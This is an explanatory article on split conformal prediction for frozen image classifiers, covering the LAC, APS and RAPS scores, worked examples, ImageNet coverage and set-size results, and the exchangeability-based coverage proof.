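# Split conformal prediction for a pretrained classifier: calibration set size, exchangeability and coverage under distribution shift

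## Classifiers, confidence scores and prediction sets

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of labels. Split conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a classifier to produce a set of labels with a known error rate. The user computes a threshold from a modest number of labelled examples, and this threshold determines which labels enter the set. If those examples resemble the inputs the classifier receives in use, the set contains the true label with a probability the user chose beforehand, such as 90%. This guarantee holds for good and bad classifiers, though bad ones produce large sets. The classifier is frozen, meaning that its weights and settings do not change while the user computes and applies the threshold.

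### What the network outputs

A neural classifier with K labels produces K raw numbers, called logits, one per label. The softmax function turns them into K positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)),

where z_k is the logit of label k. Suppose a network with only three labels gives a photograph the logits 4 for "fox squirrel", 2 for "marmot" and 1 for "mink". Softmax turns these into 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Most software would report the top label with its probability, "fox squirrel, 84%", and researchers call that top probability the model's confidence.

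The standard test bed for such classifiers is ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. Networks train on about 1.3 million images, and another 50,000 labelled images are kept for testing. With 1,000 labels, prediction sets can range from a few labels to too many to be useful. Researchers can repeatedly draw different calibration examples from the 50,000 images to set the threshold and see how much the results vary.

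Softmax outputs look like probabilities, but labels given a probability of 0.95 are not necessarily correct 95% of the time. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as perfectly calibrated if, at every confidence level p, a share p of the predictions made at that level is correct. The paper measures departures from this ideal with the expected calibration error. This is calculated by sorting predictions into 15 bands of confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaging the gaps, weighting each band by its number of predictions. The error was 5.48% for ResNet-152, a 152-layer image network, on ImageNet. It was 16.53% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images with 100 labels, where the network was overconfident, meaning that its confidence exceeded its accuracy.

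They trace the problem to the training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. Even after the network classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, moving those probabilities closer to 1 still lowers the loss, so training keeps raising them, whether or not accuracy on new images justifies it.

Newer networks are often underconfident instead. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this for three recent designs (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) on ImageNet. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly with a calibration error of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly with an error of 0.038. These errors are only roughly comparable with those of Guo and colleagues, because Hekler and colleagues used bands with equal numbers of predictions and Guo and colleagues used bands of equal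 width. A single model can also be overconfident at some confidence values and underconfident at others, which the definitions in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explicitly allow. Without further data, a user therefore cannot know whether a reported confidence of 95% is too high or too low.

### From probabilities to sets

A prediction set is the set of labels that a method returns for one input. For a clear photograph it might contain only "fox squirrel", and for a blurred one "fox squirrel", "marmot" and "mink".

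One way to build a 95% prediction set is to add labels in decreasing order of softmax probability until their total reaches 0.95. This would work if the probabilities were right. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, treat softmax outputs as a heuristic, possibly a badly overfitted one, and choose the cut-off from data instead.

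Split conformal prediction uses a nonconformity score, which is higher when the model considers a label a worse fit for an input. The simplest score, known as LAC, is one minus the label's softmax probability. The user runs the frozen classifier on a calibration set of n labelled examples and records the score of each true label. For 95% coverage, the threshold is the 95th percentile of these scores, up to a small correction. The prediction set for a new input contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

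Held-out data are labelled examples that nobody used to train the model or tune its settings. A network gives its own training images unusually high probabilities, so a threshold set on those images would be too strict for new ones. A quantile is a cut-off in a sorted list, so the 0.95 quantile of 1,000 scores is the 950th smallest. Examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) if they all come from the same source and knowing one gives no information about the next, as with repeated throws of one die. Consecutive frames of a video are not independent, and photographs from two different hospitals may not be identically distributed. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) note in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that i.i.d. data are sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary. The guarantee needs only exchangeability, a weaker condition which requires that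 the order of the examples carry no information.

### Coverage and set size

The property that the method guarantees is marginal coverage. If α is the error rate that the user accepts, Y the true label of a new input X, and C(X) the prediction set, then

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 0.05, the set contains the true label at least 95% of the time. This guarantee is marginal, meaning that the probability is averaged over all test inputs and all calibration sets the user might have drawn, so coverage can be lower than 95% for some kinds of input. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Sets that always contain the true label for group A and never for group B have 90% marginal coverage.

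Coverage alone is also easy to achieve. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that it holds even when the scores are random noise, because the sets then contain a random selection of labels large enough to reach the target. On ImageNet at a 90% target, that would be about 900 labels per photograph. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) gives the method two aims, validity (coverage at or above the chosen level) and efficiency (sets as small as possible). The usual measure of efficiency is average set size, the mean number of labels per set over many test inputs.

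Wang, Sun and Dobriban (*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, 2025) measured both on ImageNet with a 95% coverage target. In each of 100 random splits, they used 20,000 images for calibration and another 20,000 for evaluation. The table gives the averages over the splits for ResNet-152 and a large Vision Transformer, ViT-H/14.

| Network | How the sets are built | Coverage | Average set size | Sets with more than one label |
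|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Softmax at face value | 96.8% | 45.0 | 46.0% |
| ResNet-152 | Conformal, LAC score | 95.0% | 2.3 | 46.6% |
| ResNet-152 | Conformal, fewest multi-label sets | 94.9% | 249.5 | 24.9% |
| ViT-H/14 | Softmax at face value | 97.6% | 8.5 | 35.6% |
| ViT-H/14 | Conformal, LAC score | 95.0% | 1.3 | 22.4% |
| ViT-H/14 | Conformal, fewest multi-label sets | 95.0% | 136.2 | 13.5% |

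Treating the softmax outputs as true probabilities here produced sets that covered more than the target and were very large. More than half of the ResNet-152 sets held a single label, so an average of 45 implies that the remaining sets held about 97 labels on average. With the LAC score and a conformal threshold, the multi-label sets averaged fewer than four labels. The expected calibration error does not reveal this problem because it concerns only the top label, while set size also depends on how the network spreads probability over the other 999.

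The conformal rows that minimise multi-label sets use a score that returns either the top label or all 1,000. This cuts the share of ambiguous answers almost in half but makes each ambiguous answer useless, so average set size needs to be reported with another measure. Wang and colleagues propose a compromise between small sets and few ambiguous answers, arguing that users often want an unambiguous answer and that any second label may call for a human check.

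### Reading a single set

A large set means that the model cannot separate several labels for this input, either because the input is hard or because the model is weak. Among sets with only one label, the error rate can be higher than α.

The case of two labels makes this easiest to see. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, start from the fact that a set with both labels is never wrong and an empty set always is. All other errors must fall on the one-label sets, so their error rate is

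(α − P(empty set)) / P(one-label set).

If α = 0.1, no prediction set is empty, and 40% of inputs get one-label sets, the error rate among the one-label sets is 0.1/0.4, or 25%. The formula is exact when the user learns each true label immediately after the prediction. When the threshold comes from one fixed calibration set, the formula is an approximation that improves as the calibration set grows.

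With more than two labels, sets of several labels can also miss the true label, so the same reasoning gives only an upper limit on the error rate of single-label sets. For ResNet-152 with the LAC score in the table, 53.4% of the sets held one label. At an overall error rate of 5%, up to 0.05/0.534, or 9.4%, of those sets could have been wrong. For ViT-H/14 the limit is 6.4%.

An empty set means that no label scored well enough, which Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues interpret as a sign of an unfamiliar input. A set with both labels is a sign of an ambiguous input. Empty sets are rare on ImageNet at this target. Wang and colleagues found them for fewer than 0.01% of test images with most scores, and for about 0.1% with the score that produced the most empty sets.

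### Two meanings of "calibration"

Guo and colleagues use "calibration" to mean correcting a model's probabilities so that they match observed frequencies. They prefer temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the probabilities in the squirrel example change from 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 to 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does too. The user picks the T that gives the lowest loss on held-out data. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of ResNet-152 on ImageNet from 5.48% to 1.86%, and Hekler and colleagues found a drop from 0.094 to 0.016 for ConvNeXt.

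In conformal prediction, calibration means computing the threshold. This does not change the probabilities, but it produces sets with a coverage guarantee, which temperature scaling does not provide even though it improves the probabilities. Here, the calibration set is the n examples used to compute the threshold.

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction affect each other. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, studied conformal methods with adaptive scores, such as APS, which adds up the probabilities of all labels from the most probable down to the candidate. With these methods, temperature scaling brought the coverage of individual classes closer to the target but made the sets larger. *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* (2024) also reports larger sets and contains a proof that lower temperatures,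 which make a network more confident, give smaller sets on average. A user who wants both calibrated probabilities and small sets therefore has to decide how much of one to give up.

### Origins of the method

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed conformal prediction between 1996 and 1999. *Learning by Transduction*, published by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik in 1998, presented an early version that attached a confidence to each prediction of a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends on a small subset of the training examples, called support vectors. For a problem with two labels, the method makes two copies of the training data, adds the new example to each copy with a different label, and fits a machine to each. Suppose that in one copy only 5% of the examples are support vectors and the new example is among them. Under i.i.d.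 sampling, every example is equally likely to be a support vector, so either the label is wrong or an event with 5% probability has occurred. The label can therefore be rejected with 95% confidence.

This approach, now called full conformal prediction, uses every labelled example for training, but it is slow because it refits the model for each candidate label of each new input. For ImageNet, that means 1,000 training runs per image, or 20 million for the 20,000 test images used by Wang and colleagues.

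In 2002 Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues removed the refitting in *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression*. Their inductive, or split, form divides the labelled data into a proper training set, used to fit one model, and a calibration set, used to compute the scores. They tested it on a regression problem, Boston house prices, with 382 examples for training and 99 for calibration. At the 90% level the median prediction interval was 9.5 thousand dollars wide, against 7.5 for the better of two refitting methods. At 99% the split form had the narrower intervals, 15.6 against 18.8. Setting data aside therefore caused a modest loss at the 90% level, and the split form needed far less computation. Glenn Shafer introduced the name "conformal" in 2003.

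The split form also suits large pretrained networks because its coverage proof places no condition on the training data. The 2002 proof by Papadopoulos and colleagues holds the proper training set fixed and uses only the randomness of the calibration examples and the new example. The network may therefore have been trained on millions of web images that look nothing like the user's own. The user needs only the network's softmax outputs, not its weights or training data, along with labelled examples that resemble the inputs met in use and were not used for training.

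## How the threshold is computed and applied

To compute the threshold, the user runs the classifier once on each of n labelled examples and sorts the scores computed from its softmax outputs. The user then applies the same threshold to every new input.

### The four steps

The user chooses the error rate α and a nonconformity score, written s(x, y) for an input x and a candidate label y. The rest is mechanical:

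1. Score each calibration example on its true label, s_i = s(X_i, Y_i). This gives n numbers. The scores of the wrong labels play no part.
2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
3. Compute the rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The threshold q̂ is the kth smallest score.
4. For a new input x, score every label and return the set C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q̂}.

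The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues gives the procedure in this form. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) and *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) both use "largest" in their pseudocode for step 3, although the rank has to count from the smallest score. Readers who copy the procedure from research papers should therefore check the direction of the sort.

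### An example with 19 images

With n = 19 and α = 0.1, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18. Suppose the user chooses the LAC score, one minus the softmax probability of the label, and the sorted scores of the 19 true labels are

0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.19, 0.24, 0.30, 0.37, 0.45, 0.56, 0.68, **0.80**, 0.93.

The 18th smallest score is 0.80, so q̂ = 0.80, and a label enters the set if its softmax probability is at least 0.20. The network did worst on the last image, where it gave the true label a probability of 7%. If that image's score had been 0.9999, the threshold would still be 0.80, because the other scores affect it only through their order.

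For a new, easy photograph, the network returns the probabilities from the squirrel example: 0.844 for "fox squirrel", 0.114 for "marmot" and 0.042 for "mink". Only "fox squirrel" reaches 0.20, so the set has one label. For a new, blurred photograph, the probabilities are 0.48, 0.37 and 0.15, so the set contains "fox squirrel" and "marmot" but not "mink".

### Why the rank uses n + 1

The coverage guarantee applies to a new example, whose true label also has a score. There are therefore n + 1 scores, and the user knows only the n from the calibration set.

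The 19 calibration scores divide the number line into 20 gaps, counting the stretches below the smallest and above the largest. If the new example comes from the same source as the calibration examples, exchangeability makes its score equally likely to fall in any of the 20 gaps. Eighteen gaps lie below the 18th smallest score, so the new score falls at or below the threshold with probability 18/20, or 90%. When the threshold is the kth smallest of n scores, the probability is k/(n + 1), and the smallest whole number k that brings it to at least 1 − α is ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. If this rank exceeds n, no calibration score is high enough and the prediction set has to contain every label.

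Using 90% of n as the rank would set the threshold too low. With 20 calibration examples, the threshold would be the 18th smallest score, and coverage would average 18/21, or 85.7%. The correct rank is 19, which gives 90.5%. With 1,000 examples, the two ranks are 900 and 901, and coverage differs by a tenth of a percentage point.

Software can introduce errors of the same size. A standard percentile function interpolates between neighbouring scores. For the 19 scores above, the default 90% quantile in NumPy, Python's usual numerical library, is 0.704, which is too strict because it falls between the 17th and 18th scores. The sample code of Angelopoulos and Bates can make the threshold too lenient instead, which is the safer error. It requests the k/n quantile and rounds up to the next score. Because NumPy numbers the positions from 0 to n − 1, the result is the score of rank k + 1 whenever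 k is below n. For the 19 images, that gives a threshold of 0.93 instead of 0.80 and an average coverage of 95%. With 1,000 examples, the extra rank adds only 0.1 percentage points of coverage. Sorting the scores and picking the kth avoids both problems.

### Any score gives coverage

The argument about gaps holds whatever the score measures, as long as the user fixed the scoring rule before looking at the calibration data and the rule treats calibration examples and new inputs alike. Even random scores therefore reach the target coverage.

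If the score for every label of every image is a random number between 0 and 1, the threshold from 19 calibration images is 0.9 on average. Each label, right or wrong, therefore enters the prediction set with 90% probability.

A useful score gives true labels low values and wrong labels high values, so that a threshold that admits 90% of the true labels excludes most of the wrong ones. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in implementing the method. The common choices for classifiers are LAC, APS and RAPS, which need only the softmax outputs.

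### LAC, APS and RAPS

Write p_y for the softmax probability of label y, and p_(1) ≥ p_(2) ≥ … for the probabilities of all labels in decreasing order. Let r be the rank of y in that order, so that r = 1 for the top label. The scores are:

- LAC (least ambiguous set-valued classifier): s(x, y) = 1 − p_y
- APS (adaptive prediction sets): s(x, y) = p_(1) + … + p_(r)
- RAPS (regularised adaptive prediction sets): s(x, y) = p_(1) + … + p_(r) + λ · max(0, r − k_reg)

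The RAPS score is the APS score plus a penalty of λ for every place that y ranks below k_reg. The table gives the scores for the two photographs, with λ = 0.1 and k_reg = 1 for RAPS.

| Photograph and label | Softmax | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: fox squirrel | 0.844 | 0.156 | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| Easy: marmot | 0.114 | 0.886 | 0.958 | 1.058 |
| Easy: mink | 0.042 | 0.958 | 1.000 | 1.200 |
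| Blurred: fox squirrel | 0.480 | 0.520 | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| Blurred: marmot | 0.370 | 0.630 | 0.850 | 0.950 |
| Blurred: mink | 0.150 | 0.850 | 1.000 | 1.200 |

The scores are on different scales, so each needs its own threshold from the calibration set. The 0.80 threshold from the 19 images is valid only for LAC.

LAC is designed to minimize the average set size. Adding a label to an image's set increases its size by one and its coverage by the probability that the label is correct. The smallest sets with 90% coverage therefore come from adding the most probable pairs of image and label first, across all images, until coverage reaches 90%. This is the same as including every label whose probability is above a single threshold. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) proved in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* that this rule gives the smallest possible average size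 when the probabilities are the true ones. Softmax outputs only approximate the true probabilities, so in practice LAC sets are usually small but not provably the smallest.

**APS** addresses an objection from Romano and colleagues that a single cut-off treats easy and hard inputs alike. On a hard input, even the true label has a modest probability, so it is often left out. If the true probabilities were known, adding labels from the most probable down until their total reached 1 − α (here 90%) would give every input at least that coverage. APS applies this rule to the softmax outputs and uses calibration to correct the stopping point. If the total must reach 0.93 for the sets to cover 90% of the calibration images, the threshold is 0.93.

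**RAPS** corrects a weakness of APS on problems with many labels. On ImageNet, most of the 1,000 labels get tiny probabilities, and Angelopoulos and colleagues, who introduced RAPS, argue that the order of these labels is mostly due to chance. When the true label is far down this tail, its APS score is close to 1. A few per cent of such cases in the calibration set can raise the threshold so much that the prediction sets must include long stretches of the tail. The penalty in RAPS raises the scores of low-ranked labels by far more than their own probabilities do. With k_reg = 5 and λ = 0.01, the penalty for the 105th label is 1.00, which equals the sum of all the label probabilities.

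The penalty can make the sets much smaller. For ResNet-152 at a 90% target, with k_reg = 5, the average set held 11.2 labels with no penalty, 3.9 with λ = 0.01 and 2.5 with λ = 1. The user has to choose λ and k_reg on labelled images outside the calibration set, because otherwise the score would depend on the data that set the threshold. About 1,000 such images were enough to choose k_reg, and the results are not very sensitive to its value.

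### What small sets cost on hard images

Angelopoulos and colleagues also measured where coverage drops for each score. They grouped 20,000 ImageNet test images by the rank that ResNet-152 gave to the true label, a measure of how hard the image was for the network. The target coverage was 90% overall, and RAPS used k_reg = 5 and λ = 0.01. Each table cell gives coverage and average set size.

| Rank of the true label | Images | LAC | APS | RAPS |
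|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,668 | 100%, 1.5 | 95%, 5.2 | 96%, 2.5 |
| 2 to 3 | 2,578 | 81%, 2.6 | 78%, 15.7 | 80%, 6.0 |
| 4 to 6 | 717 | 23%, 3.0 | 68%, 31.7 | 70%, 9.7 |
| 7 to 10 | 334 | 0%, 2.9 | 63%, 41.0 | 60%, 11.6 |
| 11 to 100 | 622 | 0%, 2.7 | 55%, 57.8 | 26%, 14.7 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 81 | 0%, 2.4 | 23%, 96.7 | 0%, 19.1 |

LAC reaches its coverage target almost entirely on images that the network gets right or nearly right. When the true label ranked seventh or lower, LAC never included it, and its sets were no larger than for moderately hard images. A user who takes a set of two or three labels as a sign of moderate difficulty would be misled on these images. APS covers many of the hard images, but with sets of dozens of labels. RAPS with this light penalty uses much smaller sets and keeps most of the coverage gain for true labels down to about rank 10, but not for those ranked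 lower.

Grouping by the true label's rank is a harsh test because that rank is unknown when the set is made. RAPS also does better when examples are grouped by set size, which the user can see. For ResNet-152, with λ tuned for coverage across size groups, coverage in the worst group differed from the 90% target by 3.9 percentage points with RAPS, 6.7 with APS and 15.6 with LAC.

### How an empty set can arise

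The prediction set from step 4 can be empty, because no label is required to pass the threshold. With LAC and q̂ = 0.80, this happens when every label has a probability below 0.20. It cannot happen with five labels or fewer, because the largest of K probabilities that add up to 1 is at least 1/K. With 1,000 labels it can happen, for example when the network spreads its probability for a photograph over ten kinds of dog, at about 0.1 each.

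LAC also returns empty sets when the classifier is more accurate than the target requires. In *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations* (Jang and Lee, 2025), eight of nine ImageNet networks averaged less than one label per LAC set at an 80% coverage target. ViT-H/14 averaged 0.85 labels, so at least 15% of its sets were empty. Because its top label was right for 88.5% of the images, the threshold had to exclude some top labels to bring coverage down to 80%.

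Sadinle and colleagues treat such empty sets as a hint that the user could set a higher coverage target. They also propose two ways to remove them. The simpler way is to add an ordinary classifier's top label to every empty set, which cannot lower coverage and adds at most one label per affected input. The other is to loosen the thresholds step by step until no set is empty, choosing each step to increase the average set size as little as possible. This takes more work but can show that some of the affected inputs are ambiguous between several labels.

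APS, by contrast, produces empty sets when the network is very confident. Its score for the top label is that label's probability, so if q̂ is 0.95 and the network gives the top label a probability of 0.99, even that label's score exceeds the threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates prevent this by always including the label that brings the running total of probabilities to q̂ or above, which makes the sets slightly larger than those from step 4.

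Many implementations use a randomised version of APS instead. It draws one random number U between 0 and 1 for each input and counts only the fraction U of the candidate label's own probability:

s(x, y) = p_(1) + … + p_(r−1) + U · p_(r).

The random draw U is meant to make coverage hit the target exactly. If a set of k labels would cover 91% and a set of k − 1 labels 89%, choosing between them by a coin toss gives 90%. The draw changes a set by at most one label, but it can leave the set empty if that label is the only one. In an example from Romano and colleagues, three labels have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. The top label scores 0.6U, so the set is empty whenever 0.6U exceeds 0.5, which happens with probability 1/6.

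This explains the 95% in the first row of the table above, where Angelopoulos and colleagues used the randomised version. When the true label ranks first, a set can miss it only by being empty, so about 5% of these images, or nearly 800, had empty APS sets even though the network classified them correctly. With this score, it is therefore unsafe to treat an empty set as a sign of an unfamiliar input, which is how Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues interpret empty sets.

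Adding the top label to an empty prediction set is easy, and the label is usually correct. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) reports a test on BBBP, a collection of molecules with two possible labels. At a 90% target, 2.6% of the APS sets were empty and coverage was 90.6%. Filling the empty sets with the top label raised coverage to 93.0%, so the added label was right about nine times in ten. The user has to decide whether to accept the extra coverage or keep coverage at the target.

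### Set sizes on ordinary ImageNet images

Kasa and Taylor (2023) compared the scores on several networks in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*. They used half of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to set the threshold and the other half to test it, and averaged the results over ten random splits. They refer to LAC as THR. For RAPS, they fixed λ = 0.01 and k_reg = 5 for convolutional networks such as ResNet, and λ = 0.1 and k_reg = 2 for transformers such as ViT.

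Jang and Lee report results for newer networks as medians over 100 random splits, with 20,000 images for calibration and 20,000 for testing. For RAPS, they used half of the calibration images to tune the penalty. The table shows average set sizes at a 90% target. Coverage was between 89.7% and 90.2% in every case.

| Network | Accuracy of top label | LAC | APS | RAPS | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
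| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 2.05 | 9.06 | 3.78 | Kasa and Taylor |
| ViT-S | 81.3% | 1.37 | 4.53 | 1.72 | Kasa and Taylor |
| DeiT-S | 81.3% | 1.42 | 90.53 | 2.09 | Kasa and Taylor |
| ViT-B | 84.6% | 1.19 | 4.64 | 1.54 | Kasa and Taylor |
| ResNet-50, more accurate version | 80.8% | 1.47 | 34.62 | 2.68 | Jang and Lee |
| Swin-V2-B | 83.9% | 1.24 | 7.63 | 2.08 | Jang and Lee |
| ViT-H/14 | 88.5% | 1.03 | 6.08 | 1.26 | Jang and Lee |

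LAC sets shrink steadily as accuracy rises. For ViT-H/14 they average 1.03 labels, because the top label alone almost reaches the target coverage. The size of APS sets does not follow accuracy. ViT-S and DeiT-S are equally accurate, yet the APS sets of DeiT-S are 20 times as large. The newer ResNet-50 is more accurate than the older one, but its APS sets are almost four times as large. The likely reason is that DeiT-S and the newer ResNet-50 spread more probability over the hundreds of unlikely labels. This hardly affects LAC, which tests each label's probability separately, and the penalty in RAPS suppresses most of the effect.

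Networks pretrained on general image collections show a similar spread between scores. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (2024) reports average prediction set sizes at 90% coverage for three scores. The averages range from 1.36 to 7.50 labels for DINOv2-B, trained on unlabeled images, and from 3.03 to 9.50 for CLIP, trained on images paired with captions.

RAPS set sizes from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on the penalty. Angelopoulos and colleagues tuned the penalty weight λ for small sets and measured an average of 2.57 labels for a ResNet-50 with 76.1% accuracy, while Kasa and Taylor measured 3.78 for a ResNet-50 with the same accuracy. Angelopoulos and colleagues also applied temperature scaling first, so the penalty may not account for the whole gap.

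LAC produces small sets for the best networks, but those sets cover hard images poorly. Jang and Lee added slight noise to each image, measured how much the network's output changed, and used this measure of difficulty to sort the images into 50 groups of equal size. For ViT-H/14 at the 90% target, coverage in the worst group was 47% with LAC and 74% with RAPS, while APS kept every group within 4.3 percentage points of the target. Computing a separate LAC threshold for each level of difficulty also kept every group within 4.3 points, with an average of 1.30 labels per set compared with 6.08 for APS. However, each of these thresholds is based on only a fraction of the calibration images.

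## Why exchangeability guarantees coverage

The argument about the 20 gaps requires a new score to be equally likely to fall into any of them. This holds if the examples are exchangeable and the user fixed the score function before seeing the calibration data.

### What exchangeable means

Let Z_1, …, Z_m be random examples, each consisting of an input and its true label. They are exchangeable if, for every reordering σ of the numbers 1 to m,

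(Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(m)) has the same joint distribution as (Z_1, …, Z_m).

*A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) states the condition more concretely: whatever m values are observed, all m! orders in which they could have appeared are equally likely.

I.i.d. examples are always exchangeable. If each has the distribution p, the joint probability of the values z_1, …, z_m is p(z_1) · p(z_2) · … · p(z_m), which does not depend on their order.

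Exchangeable examples need not be independent. If a pool holds ten photographs, three of them of squirrels, and someone draws two at random without putting the first back, the probability of a squirrel followed by another animal is 3/10 × 7/9 = 7/30. The probability of another animal followed by a squirrel is 7/10 × 3/9, also 7/30. The draws are exchangeable because their order doesn't affect the probability. They are not independent, because the second photograph has a 2/9 chance of showing a squirrel if the first does and a 3/9 chance if it doesn't. A random split of a labelled dataset also draws examples without replacement.

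A shared cause can also make exchangeable examples dependent. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (Kuchibhotla, 2020) gives the case in which each example combines its own random part with a random factor common to all. For instance, a clinic might choose one of two scanners at random and take every image with it. If one scanner produces darker images, a dark first image makes a dark second image more likely, but every ordering of the same images is still equally likely. By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence has this structure, with the examples drawn i.i.d. from a randomly chosen distribution.

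Identically distributed data need not be exchangeable. Suppose someone tosses a coin and records the result twice, then tosses again and records the new result once. Each of the three entries is heads half the time, but heads-heads-tails has probability 1/4 and heads-tails-heads has probability 0. Similarly, video frames are not exchangeable because neighbouring frames resemble each other more than distant ones do.

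### The proof

The user has n calibration examples. The new example is number n + 1, and its label is unknown. Suppose for now that no two scores are equal.

1. **The scores are exchangeable.** One function s turns every example into a number, S_i = s(X_i, Y_i). Reordering the examples reorders the scores in the same way and changes nothing else, so exchangeable examples have exchangeable scores.
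2. **Every rank is equally likely for the new score.** Let R be the position of S_{n+1} when all n + 1 scores stand in increasing order. Exactly one of the scores is the smallest, and exchangeability gives each of them the same chance of being it, namely 1/(n + 1). The same holds for the second smallest and every later position, so R takes each value from 1 to n + 1 with probability 1/(n + 1).
3. **Coverage depends only on the rank.** The prediction set contains the true label exactly when S_{n+1} ≤ q̂, where q̂ is the kth smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below S_{n+1}, which means R ≤ k.
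4. **Counting gives the bounds.** The probability that R ≤ k is k/(n + 1). Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, and rounding up adds less than 1,

1 − α ≤ P(Y_{n+1} ∈ C(X_{n+1})) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

If k equals n + 1, the set contains every label, so coverage is 1, which is also what k/(n + 1) gives.

Step 1 requires exchangeable examples and a fixed score function. Step 2 requires distinct scores, so that each has its own rank. Steps 3 and 4 involve only counting, and no step requires independence.

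Without ties, the average coverage is exactly k/(n + 1) for every classifier and every dataset that meets the conditions. At a 90% target, this is close to 90% even for small n.

| Calibration examples (n) | Rank of the threshold (k) | Average coverage | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90.9% | 99.1% |
| 50 | 46 | 90.2% | 92.0% |
| 100 | 91 | 90.1% | 91.0% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 90.0% | 90.1% |

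A small calibration set does not lower average coverage, but it means the coverage of any single threshold can be far from that average.

### Tied scores

When scores are tied, the upper bound can fail, but the lower bound still holds. The proofs in *Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)* (2025) and *Beyond Prediction Residuals* (2026) attach an independent random number between 0 and 1 to each score and use it only to order equal scores. The resulting pairs are exchangeable and all different, so the rank R of the new pair is again equally likely to be any number from 1 to n + 1. If R ≤ k, at most k − 1 calibration pairs come before the new one, so the new score is at most the kth smallest calibration score. Coverage is therefore at least k/(n + 1).

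Coverage can be higher, because the true label enters the prediction set when its score equals q̂, even if its random tie-breaking number ranks it behind the threshold. The random numbers are used only in the proof, so the user's procedure does not change.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in their textbook that ties raise the upper bound on coverage by at most the probability that the new score equals some calibration score. This probability can be large. Suppose the score is 0 for the network's top label and 1 for every other label, the target is 90%, and n = 1,000. If the network is right 95% of the time, about 950 calibration scores are 0, so the threshold is 0 and every set contains just the top label. Coverage is then 95%, well above the 90.1% bound for distinct scores. If the network is right only 85% of the time, the threshold is almost certainly 1, so every set contains all the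 labels and coverage is 100%.

Only ties at the threshold matter, and scores computed from softmax outputs rarely tie there unless the software rounds them heavily. Ties are more common with scores that take few values. *Conformal Cascade* (2026), which applies the method to language models arranged in tiers, attributes its sometimes measuring error rates below α to ties. Angelopoulos and Bates note that adding a tiny amount of random noise to the scores always restores the upper bound. The noise must be added to the scores of both calibration examples and candidate labels.

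### Why the score function has to be fixed

If the user builds the score function from the calibration examples, the function no longer treats the new example like the others, and step 1 fails. Kuchibhotla illustrates this by subtracting an average from each of n exchangeable numbers. The results are still exchangeable if the average includes all n numbers, because an average does not depend on order, or if it comes from a separate batch. But if it includes only the first n − 1 numbers, each of those pulls the average towards itself and the last one does not, so the last result tends to be further from zero. Tuning a score function on the calibration set puts the new example in the position of that last number.

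A frozen classifier avoids the problem because its training is over. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat the training data as given, so s is a fixed function. The calibration examples and the new example then only need to be exchangeable given the training data. This condition fails if the network was trained on some of the calibration images.

It can also fail when the calibration set is used to choose the model. In an exercise from the same textbook, a user keeps whichever of two pretrained models has the lower error on the calibration set, then takes the threshold from the same examples. The guarantee no longer holds, even though neither model trained on those examples. The chosen model's lower error may be partly due to chance on these n examples, and that advantage does not carry over to the new example.

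Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction*, measured how using the same data for tuning and calibration affects coverage. They used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with a 90% coverage target and 1,000 calibration images, and tuned each method either on those images or on separate ones. Reuse caused negligible extra deviation from the target for methods that tune only a few numbers, such as RAPS and temperature scaling. The extra deviation was clearly larger for vector scaling, which tunes separate numbers for each class, and for a method that retrains a layer of the network.

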